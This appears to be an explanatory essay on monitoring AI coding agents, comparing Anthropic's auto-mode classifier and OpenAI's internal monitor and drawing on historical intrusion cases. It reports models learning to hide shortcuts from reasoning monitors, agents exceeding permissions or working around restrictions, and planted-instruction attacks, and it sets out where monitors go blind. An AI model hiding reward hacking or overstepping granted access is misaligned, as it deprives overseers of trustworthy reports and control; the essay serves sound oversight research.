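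Older models from the same company may be closer to the second case than the first, since they were often trained on similar data. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. A monitor from another company might be more independent, although it could share some of the same blind spots. Giving monitors different evidence can also make them more independent. If one reads only machine logs and another reads only the chain of thought, they can't both be misled by the same sentence. Together they cover a wide set of signals, even though each sees only a few.

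### When the watched party reacts

Even an honest monitor can do worse with more information if that information changes what the watched party does. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example in which an expert who wants to look competent must choose between options 1 and 0, which are equally likely to be right. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and the experts don't know which they are.

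A good expert's private information is always correct when option 1 is right, but correct only half the time when option 0 is right. A bad expert's information is correct half the time in both cases. An employer does best if the expert follows this information. A good expert would then be right 3/4 of the time and a bad one half of the time, for an average of 5/8.

If the employer sees only whether the choice succeeded, the chance that the expert is good is 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Success makes the expert look better, so the expert follows the private information.

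If the employer also sees which option the expert chose, the employer's impression of the expert depends on that choice too. The table shows the chance that the expert is good, assuming for now that experts follow their information.

| | Option 1 was right | Option 0 was right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0 and sometimes looks better, so an expert whose information favors 0 would still choose 1. Experts therefore can't all be following their information. In Prat's example, they make the same choice whatever they know, so the employer's success rate falls from 5/8 to 1/2 and the employer learns nothing about which experts are good.

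If good experts could recognize at least three quarters of the cases in which option 0 is right, watching their choices would no longer make them conform, and the employer would gain from seeing more. Prat also shows that the better an employer can observe results, the safer it is to observe choices, because experts who fear a visible failure are less inclined to conform.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that observing results can also make things worse when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. For example, a safety inspector who wants to be right as often as possible might approve a machine that is 95% likely to be safe, even if a 5% chance of an explosion is unacceptable.

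Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows another way that information can backfire. When it becomes easier to learn about someone's performance, threats can become less credible. Suppose a manager threatens to dismiss anyone who misses a target. A manager who knows nothing else will carry out the threat, but one who can find out that the employee is good and was unlucky will be tempted to make an exception. Employees who expect exceptions have less reason to work hard. A simple monitor that blocks every database deletion has the same advantage over one that considers excuses, but it also blocks the deletions that users want.

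None of these models contradicts Blackwell's theorem, which compares sources of information about a state of the world that stays the same whichever source the observer uses. In Prat's model, the expert acts differently depending on what the employer sees, so seeing more doesn't just add a signal to the same evidence. Once the expert has acted, seeing more can only help, as the theorem implies, so the employer would ideally promise beforehand not to look and then look anyway. In Crémer's model, the problem is that the manager can't promise to ignore the information. In Tirole's, the owner receives a supervisor's report, which may omit what the supervisor saw.

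### Reading a signal and training on it

If training rewards a language model for how its record looks, the model will tend to produce records that look good, much as a person with a career to protect might. In an early demonstration, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Google has since described a case that happened by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here means a way of earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. To estimate the effect of such training, Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's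 Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that judged by the model's words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence.

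The effect may vary between models. Cheng also reports that Gemini models, including weaker ones, can control the contents of their chain of thought better than OpenAI's models. Pachocki used this ability, along with one other, as an indirect measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

Google's accident is a strong argument against training on the reasoning but a weak one against letting a monitor read it, because reading a finished record doesn't change it. The problem arises when the monitor's verdicts influence training, even indirectly. If engineers test ten versions of a model and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may be selecting for reasoning that doesn't trigger the monitor as well as for good behavior. Developers who want to use some signals in training can keep others out of it entirely, so that at least one monitor reads evidence that the model has never been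 rewarded for changing.

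## Two AI companies' monitors in daily use

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor coding agents in daily use, but they made almost opposite choices about what the monitor sees. The monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, partly because Anthropic feared that the agent's words would sway the monitor. The monitor that OpenAI built for its employees' coding agents reads everything, including the chain of thought. Both companies report good results, but we can't tell from these results which design is better, because the monitors have different jobs and the companies measured them differently.

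### What Anthropic's monitor replaces

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic observed that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users could avoid the requests by turning off the checks or by confining the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that takes work to set up and breaks tasks that need the network. In March 2026, Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides in the user's place whether an action may run. At launch the classifier was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

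Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without checking, because these actions can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier judges everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

An agent might take a dangerous action because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions that an outsider planted, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes because its staff had recorded real examples of them. An overeager agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The classifier has to judge whether the user authorized an action, and it is instructed to treat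 anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a user asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which was clear from the request and the command alone, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing that role.

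### What the classifier doesn't see

Anthropic removes two parts of the record before the classifier reads it. The first is everything the agent writes apart from its actions, because that text could lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

The second is the results that tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages. Outsiders can plant instructions there, and a classifier that never reads the instructions can't follow them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs this material. If an instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the user still didn't ask for that.

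The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's queries, so it can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", which the user never named. The agent may have found that name by querying the system, or it may have made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the results helps protect the classifier against planted instructions.

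A similar problem arises when one agent hands part of a task to another. The second agent's record has the first agent's instructions where a user's would normally be, so the whole task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the instructions can still be compared with the user's words. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

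A separate screen scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the screen adds a warning to return to what the user asked for. Auto mode as a whole therefore sees more than its classifier does. To succeed, planted instructions would have to get past the screen, change what the agent does, and lead to an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that has never read them.

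### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This is direct evidence from a working product that a monitor can do better with less information, but it is rather thin. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and the set contained only 52 actions, so a modest difference could be due to chance. The version with more information also added the agent's text and the tool results at the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether one of them caused most of the decline in performance.

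Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent fewer chances to influence the classifier. If length was the problem, a model that handles long texts better could safely use the full record. But if the agent's account was persuasive, even that model might be misled, and Anthropic would have a lasting reason to withhold the account.

The classifier given only tool calls blocked more actions of every kind, so its low miss rate doesn't mean it was better at recognizing dangerous ones. Without the user's messages, it had no way to identify which unusual actions the user wanted.

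### A quick filter before a careful review

The classifier works in two stages:

1. It reads the record and gives a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same record again and reasons in writing before making the final decision.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the 52 overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. The overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward.

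| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action but can't block one that the first stage allowed. If $F_1$ and $R_1$ are the first stage's false positive rate and recall, and $f_2$ and $r_2$ are the shares of flagged harmless and flagged dangerous actions that the second stage still blocks, then

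$$F = F_1 f_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R = R_1 r_2.$$

From the table, $f_2$ is about 0.05 and $r_2$ is about 0.89 for overeager actions. The careful review cleared 95% of the false alarms but also released 11% of the overeager actions that the quick filter had caught. This tradeoff is worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, the careful review would raise the share of justified blocks from about 1% to 17%.

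The arrangement also saves money. If a careful review cost 20 times as much as the quick filter, filtering first would cut the average cost of checking a harmless call from 20 units to about 2.7, because only 8.5% of harmless calls need the second stage. Both stages read the same text up to the final instruction, so the second can also reuse most of the first's computation.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. That result is consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also adjusted the first stage using these same actions, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new ones. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed.

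In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. More signals might not have helped much, because the evidence about consent was mostly in messages the classifier had already read.

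If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% would cause at least one mistaken block in about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless calls to the classifier. Auto mode limits the disruption by telling the agent why the action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode asks the user.

### What changed by August

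Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. By then the classifier was using more signals.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. The classifier is now told whether the agent is about to send code somewhere public, private or trusted. The command alone may not show whether the code is going to a team's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which may be a leak. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also sees the current state of the project's files.

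The miss rate on the artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that were new to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also added rules about handling confidential data, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the new facts.

Still, Anthropic got better results by choosing additional signals carefully while withholding the ones it distrusted. The added signals come from the repository instead of the agent's description of it, and they are directly relevant to how much damage an action could do. This is a good reason not to read the March comparison as a case for giving a monitor as few signals as possible.

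### Auto mode and human reviewers

Anthropic also tested whether auto mode is safer than the human approval it replaced. It hired 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers missed, and missed six that they blocked. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

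The gap is too large to dismiss, although the testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because a bad command in their test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic reports no false positive rate from this study for either the people or the classifier.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

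These figures could be misleading because users choose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work where mistakes are serious, even if the approval itself does no harm.

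About 10% of the sessions that Gusto's AI tools team analyzed included a block by auto mode. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocks were correct. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 harmless calls to the classifier.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about monitoring. Attempts succeeded 19% of the time without review and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer,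 which OpenAI has since updated.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

OpenAI instead monitors its employees' coding agents for actions that go against their users' intentions or the company's security rules, because these agents can reach some internal systems and read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reads the full conversation: the instructions, the agent's messages and chain of thought, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. It finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns a category and severity level, and passes suspicious cases to people.

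OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later outside estimate that the monitor could review 99.2% of the traffic from internal coding agents but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

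Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest level. Even if the total was only 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, so the false positive rate at this level was at most 0.005%. This shows that a monitor can read a great deal without overwhelming its reviewers with serious-looking alerts.

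A low alert rate does not measure recall, however, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an even lower rate. OpenAI's main evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, plus others that might have gone unnoticed. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. A monitor with 90% recall would catch all of five reported incidents about 59% of the time, but all of 30 only about 4% of the time.

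Employees also report what they can see, such as an agent that uploads a file it shouldn't have. Incidents that nobody noticed are probably harder for the monitor to catch too, so its recall on reported incidents may overstate its recall on the rest. Tarre notes that OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended work. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways.

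The wide view had practical benefits. The monitor's findings led OpenAI to rewrite instructions that had encouraged agents to work around restrictions, which made that behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. An investigator can find such a cause more easily by seeing an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions together than by knowing only that it misbehaved.

OpenAI argues that having software read every conversation can reduce human intrusion on privacy, because people see only the conversations that look problematic. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is for people to read a large sample of conversations, but weaker if the alternative is to collect less, because the full records still have to exist somewhere for the software to read them.

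### From activation probes to investigating agents

By October 29, 2026, the monitor was one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automatic layers, followed by a human response:

- **Layer 0, activation probes.** These small classifiers read the agent's activations as it works.
- **Layer 1, a model-based reviewer.** A language model reviews what the agent did. This is the kind of work that the March monitor did with the full conversation.
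- **Layer 2, an investigative agent.** An agent can look for evidence as well as judge what it receives. It could, for instance, open a file that the conversation only mentions.
- **Layer 3, an automated investigation.** This is the last automatic step before people respond.

A probe is cheap because the model has already done most of the work. In its simplest form, a probe gives each activation $h_i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes

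$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Its makers learn the weights from labeled examples, and a high score $s$ means that the activations resemble those in the bad cases. With 10,000 activations, this takes 10,000 multiplications, compared with billions for each word that a large language model reads. An operator can therefore afford to run a probe all the time and save the expensive layers for suspicious cases.

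Probes also don't depend on what the model writes down, which is useful if models become harder to monitor through their reasoning, as Pachocki expects. But a probe can only use what the model represents. If an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy and deletes it, its activations may look much like those of an agent deleting a real test copy, though the machine's records would show the difference. Probes are therefore probably a better defense against deliberate misbehavior than against honest mistakes.

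A layered system can also miss bad cases as they pass from one layer to the next. If each of three layers examined only what the previous one had flagged, and each caught 90% of the bad cases it received, the system would catch only about 73% overall. The first layer, which uses the least compute, matters most because later layers never see the cases it misses. That is why Anthropic had its quick filter err on the side of blocking, and a designer who uses probes as a filter has the same reason to set their alarm thresholds low.

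OpenAI also runs probes, which are classifiers that read activations, in the public versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, Terra. The probes focus on sensitive subjects and can intervene while the model is working. OpenAI says that Sol's protections against computer crime together block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request with a less capable model. It is hard to judge how well the probes distinguish harmful from harmless activity without knowing how much harmless activity they block.

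### Why the results can't be ranked

The table compares Anthropic's classifier with OpenAI's monitor as each company described it in March.

| | Anthropic's classifier | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The full conversation, including the chain of thought and tool results |
| When it decides | Before an action runs | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
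| What it looks for | Dangerous actions the user didn't authorize | Conduct at odds with the user's intent or company rules |
| What an alarm does | Blocks the action, so the agent tries another way | Sends the session to people |
| Known false alarms | 0.4% of real calls | No rate given; about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions |
| Known misses | 17% of 52 overeager actions | None of the incidents that employees reported |

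The difference in timing partly explains the difference in inputs. Anthropic's classifier has to decide while a user waits, so a short record helps. It also works in a product that reads files and web pages from anyone, and if planted text got a harmful action past the classifier, the damage could follow within seconds. OpenAI's monitor has time to read a long record, but it can't stop an action that an agent took half an hour ago. Tarre reports that OpenAI would like a faster review and might eventually check actions before they run. It would then face some of the same pressure to shorten what the monitor reads.

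The false alarms differ in effect as well as number. A mistaken block by auto mode usually leads to one retry, so Anthropic can tolerate a higher rate than OpenAI could if each false alarm took up an investigator's time. The two rates are also hard to compare because one is per action and the other is per session, and a session can contain hundreds of actions.

The companies are also looking for different problems. When an agent deletes too many files in an effort to be helpful, the danger is visible in its command. An agent working toward a goal of its own might do nothing visibly wrong for a long time, and its reasoning could be the only evidence. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary because its classifier can catch a dangerous action even when the model hides its reasons, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can expose bad intentions behind actions that look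 harmless.

Even Anthropic's own figures can't be ranked against each other, because they reflect how hard each set of cases was at least as much as any change in the classifier. The classifier caught 83% of the real overeager actions, 94% of the artificial data leaks, 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers, and 93% of Apollo's attacks after the improvements.

A fair comparison would run the same model on the same sessions, with the same labels and false positive rate, and add the agent's reasoning, its other messages and the tool results to the monitor's input one at a time. It would also need far more than 52 dangerous actions. With 500, the uncertainty around a miss rate of 17% would shrink to about three percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a difference large enough to change a monitor's design.

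## Intrusions discovered through an unrelated signal

Reports of real intrusions can't replace a controlled comparison like that, but they record what revealed the intruder. In three well-documented cases, it was information the system didn't need for its work: a billing record, a log of which programs opened which mailboxes, and the time a login took. In a fourth, software built to detect intruders raised the alarm, but nobody acted on it. All the intruders were people, so the cases apply to AI monitors only by analogy. But a coding agent leaves similar traces, because it also uses processor time, opens files and runs up charges.

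### A 75-cent accounting error

In August 1986, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, found an error in its accounts for shared computer time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* puts the error at 75 cents. Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who investigated, traced it to someone who had used about nine seconds of computer time without paying, according to a quotation from him in *Process accounting*, a mailing list post (Slick, 2019).

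*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an intrusion that a laboratory discovered because its accounting program couldn't balance its books. Somebody had created a new account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers. The staff deleted the account, but then caught someone with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines to capture the intruder's keystrokes. Over the next ten months they watched the intruder attack about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defense contractors, and get into more than 30. West Germany later arrested three hackers for allegedly selling military passwords to the Soviets.

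Login checks were little use against this intruder, who guessed default passwords, found other passwords in users' files and preferred to take over unused accounts. The intruder also disconnected on seeing a system manager logged in, and turned off accounting and audit records wherever possible. The accounting program detected the intrusion because each account should have had a matching billing address, and the intruder had created an account without one.

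The laboratory already needed this signal for billing, so keeping it added almost no expense. But tracing the intruder took nearly a year, and Stoll put the cost of the computing, network time and tracking at over $100,000. If the 75-cent discrepancy had been the only sign, without the outside warning and the tampering that followed, the staff might have deleted the account and looked no further.

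The team misread some of its other unexpected clues. When the intruder transferred files, the team timed how long the replies took to cross the network, and the delays suggested the intruder was overseas. The intruder also sometimes used German passwords. But the team was convinced that the intruder was a Berkeley student, so these clues only puzzled them.

### A mail log that few customers had

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and into 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

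The group had obtained one of the keys that Microsoft uses to sign *tokens*, the passes that show a user has logged in. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. The mail system therefore accepted the group's forged tokens. Microsoft could have caught the forgeries by checking each token against a list of those it had issued, as Google does where possible.

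A log called MailItemsAccessed exposed the group. It records when a program opens items in a mailbox, and a mail service can deliver messages without it. The State Department's security staff had used the log to list the applications that normally opened its mailboxes, and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something else did. They first noticed odd activity on June 15, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, the application involved didn't normally read mail there. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

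The alerts were inconclusive because the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. The State Department rated the event as moderate but investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed the group had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens.

The State Department could read the log only because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, which few if any of the other victims had. Organizations also needed to be able to analyze the log, which was very large. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few did so in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's staff had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access when they wrote their rules.

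Microsoft has since opened the log to customers with standard licences. Kahsen (2024), in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, warned government customers that the change could increase the log data flowing into their security systems up to tenfold. CISA reports that Microsoft also extended the default retention period for such logs from 90 to 180 days. CISA (2025) later published a step-by-step guide to using the new logs, evidently because it thought access alone wouldn't be enough.

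The State Department had chosen this signal to detect unusual mailbox access and knew which details in it mattered, so its discovery owed less to luck than the laboratory's, which came from billing records. The case therefore supports choosing extra signals carefully at least as much as collecting everything.

### A login that took half a second longer

In early 2024, someone put a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) in two new versions of XZ Utils, a free data compression package used on Linux systems. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two versions to late February and March 9. The backdoor interfered with ssh, a standard program for logging in to another machine, and would probably have let the attacker run commands without permission.

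Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported the backdoor on March 29. Over several weeks Freund, who is not a security researcher, had noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time on a development version of Debian, a Linux system, and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In Freund's measurements, a refused login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. The program on the user's side used 0.2 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second was spent waiting for the server. A monitor that recorded only the processor time of the user's program would have shown no change.

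The attacker had prepared for the ordinary checks. The code that activated the backdoor was only in the release packages, so people who reviewed the public source code couldn't see it. The rest was in compressed files disguised as test data. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some of the tools programmers use to examine running software. The connection between ssh and XZ was easy to miss too, because ssh doesn't use XZ directly. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified ssh to work with another program that does.

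The delay occurred because the backdoor had to search through tables of function names in memory before it could replace its target function. The attacker did know about the memory errors and tried to remove them in the second version, so an unrelated signal can stop working once an intruder learns that people have noticed it.

Timing a login takes almost no effort and requires no stored data. Tracing the half-second delay to a compression library was much harder, and it took someone with both the skill and the willingness to investigate. The discovery also came at a fortunate time, when few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release software.

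### Alarms that nobody acted on

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, a US retail chain, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press coverage and outside analyses, so some details may be wrong.

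According to the report, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behavior on one of its servers around November 28. A separate malware detector made by FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server on November 30, when the thieves installed software to send out the stolen data, and again around December 2, when they updated that software. They began sending the data out on December 2. Target's staff didn't respond to the alerts and hadn't allowed FireEye's product to delete malware automatically. Target's executives testified that they learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12. The Daily Dot, summarizing a Businessweek investigation, reports that the company then found the FireEye alerts in its logs.

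More signals would probably not have helped Target, which already had alerts about the right server from two products. The FireEye alert had the uninformative name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that employees may have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. This is a guess, but it fits Axelsson's prediction that security officers who face mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all.

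Target could have made better use of the signals it had. FireEye's product had identified the outside servers the stolen data would go to. An alert that combined those addresses with the antivirus warning would have been much harder to mistake for routine noise. The State Department's rules supplied such context, including which application was involved and whose mailbox it had opened. That may be one reason its staff pursued an alert even though it was ambiguous, while Target's staff ignored an urgent one.

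### Recording a signal and raising an alarm

An operator can record a signal for later investigation without letting it trigger an alarm. Recording uses storage but interrupts nobody, while an alarm takes up someone's attention every time the signal varies for a harmless reason.

A signal that would be useless as an alarm can still be worth recording. Suppose a log entry appears in 90% of intrusions and 1% of harmless sessions.

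- **As an alarm.** If one session in 10,000 is an intrusion, fewer than 1% of the alarms will be real.
- **As a record.** If an investigator already thinks there is a one in ten chance that an intruder was behind a session, finding the entry raises that chance to 91%.

In Stoll's investigation, the intruder had been dialing out through the modems of a defense contractor in Virginia, whose phone bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. The contractor hadn't noticed the pattern, and an alarm on short phone calls would have been absurd. But once Stoll knew what to look for, he could tell from the bills that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory detected them.

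Microsoft's investigators had a similar advantage after they identified and disabled the stolen key. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery. The investigators could then identify the group's activity with high confidence from a signature that would have meant little to them before they knew about the theft.

The Commerce Department didn't have the costlier licence when Storm-0558 broke in, so Microsoft hadn't been collecting the department's detailed log. Microsoft switched the log on after telling the department about the intrusion, but couldn't supply the earlier data. Commerce could then watch for new activity but couldn't fully assess what the group had already done. Microsoft also had no logs that showed how or when the group stole the key. It normally kept logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before May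 15, the published date.

Records also have to be usable. Stoll's team found that the times in the laboratory's accounting files were off by several minutes because the computers' clocks had drifted. The times in the local network's records were off by several hours, and nobody knew their format.

Relying on records delays discovery, because someone first needs a reason to look. The State Department noticed odd activity on June 15, two days after the earliest mailbox access it reported to the FBI. Storm-0558 first reached Commerce's data on June 6, but Commerce didn't find out until Microsoft told it on June 23. It found out only because the State Department's alerts had started an investigation.

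Stoll's team got much of the benefit of both approaches by recording widely but setting alarms for only a few events. Printers captured everything the intruder typed, and the team used the printouts to decide what deserved an alarm. One alarm paged an operator when anyone used an account the intruder had stolen. Another went off when someone opened fake memos about military research, which the team had planted as bait and nobody had a legitimate reason to read. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for technicians to finish tracing the call.

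The team had also put its recorders outside the operating system, where even an intruder with full control of the computer couldn't detect them. An operator who wants reliable records of what a coding agent does has the same reason to keep them on a machine the agent can't reach.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases show that discovering an intrusion sometimes depends on an unrelated signal. That signal was different each time, which supports recording a wide range of signals. An operator who had learned from Stoll to check billing records would still have missed the forged tokens and the XZ backdoor.

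These cases can't show how often such signals are useful, because people don't usually write reports about accounting errors that turn out to be typing mistakes. We can't tell from Freund's story whether programmers investigate ten harmless slowdowns or ten million for each backdoor they find. An operator would need a rough idea of that ratio before setting an alarm for slow logins.

The right signal is also easy to pick out after an intrusion is discovered. Beforehand, a monitor would have had to watch all the other signals too, and each would have added false alarms.

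Published cases leave out intrusions that no signal revealed, which makes every kind of monitoring look more successful than it is. Attempts stopped by an ordinary password check also rarely become well known. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often an unusual clue reveals an intruder that routine checks missed.

Stoll's article concludes that this intruder probably differed from others only in that someone noticed, monitored and documented the break-ins. The printouts also recorded attacks on other computers, so they provide a rare estimate of how much usually goes unnoticed. The intruder tried to log in to about 220 computers that were available at the time, and only five sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. This isn't a true detection rate, because other sites may have noticed and kept quiet. It suggests that ordinary monitoring was poor in the 1980s,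 but not that billing records would have worked better at the other sites.

The State Department could supply some of the missing evidence about its own rule, Big Yellow Taxi. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the rule had raised false alarms before June 2023, but not how many. If it had gone off five times in three years, it would be an excellent alarm, but if it had gone off 5,000 times, the discovery would look more like luck. Any operator can collect this evidence by recording what caused each alarm, including the false ones.

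## What wide monitoring costs in money, attention and privacy

Recording a signal, storing the record and having it read carry different costs and risks. Recording is usually cheap, although it can slow machines down and, if it involves decrypting traffic, create security holes. Keeping records takes storage and puts private material at risk of theft. The largest expense is usually having a person or an expensive model read the records. An operator can therefore often afford to record far more than anyone examines, but privacy law may prohibit keeping all of it.

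### Having a model read the whole record

The cost of a language-model monitor depends mostly on how much text it reads. If each step a coding agent takes adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the record, and a session has 200 steps, a monitor that reads the record once, at the end, reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that must approve every step, and rereads the whole record each time, reads about 20 million. Reusing earlier computation makes the repeated text cheaper, but there is still a strong reason to give a short record to a monitor that acts before each command.

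Activation probes avoid most of this expense. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They compared the probes, which read activations from one layer of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with language models that read the same conversations as text.

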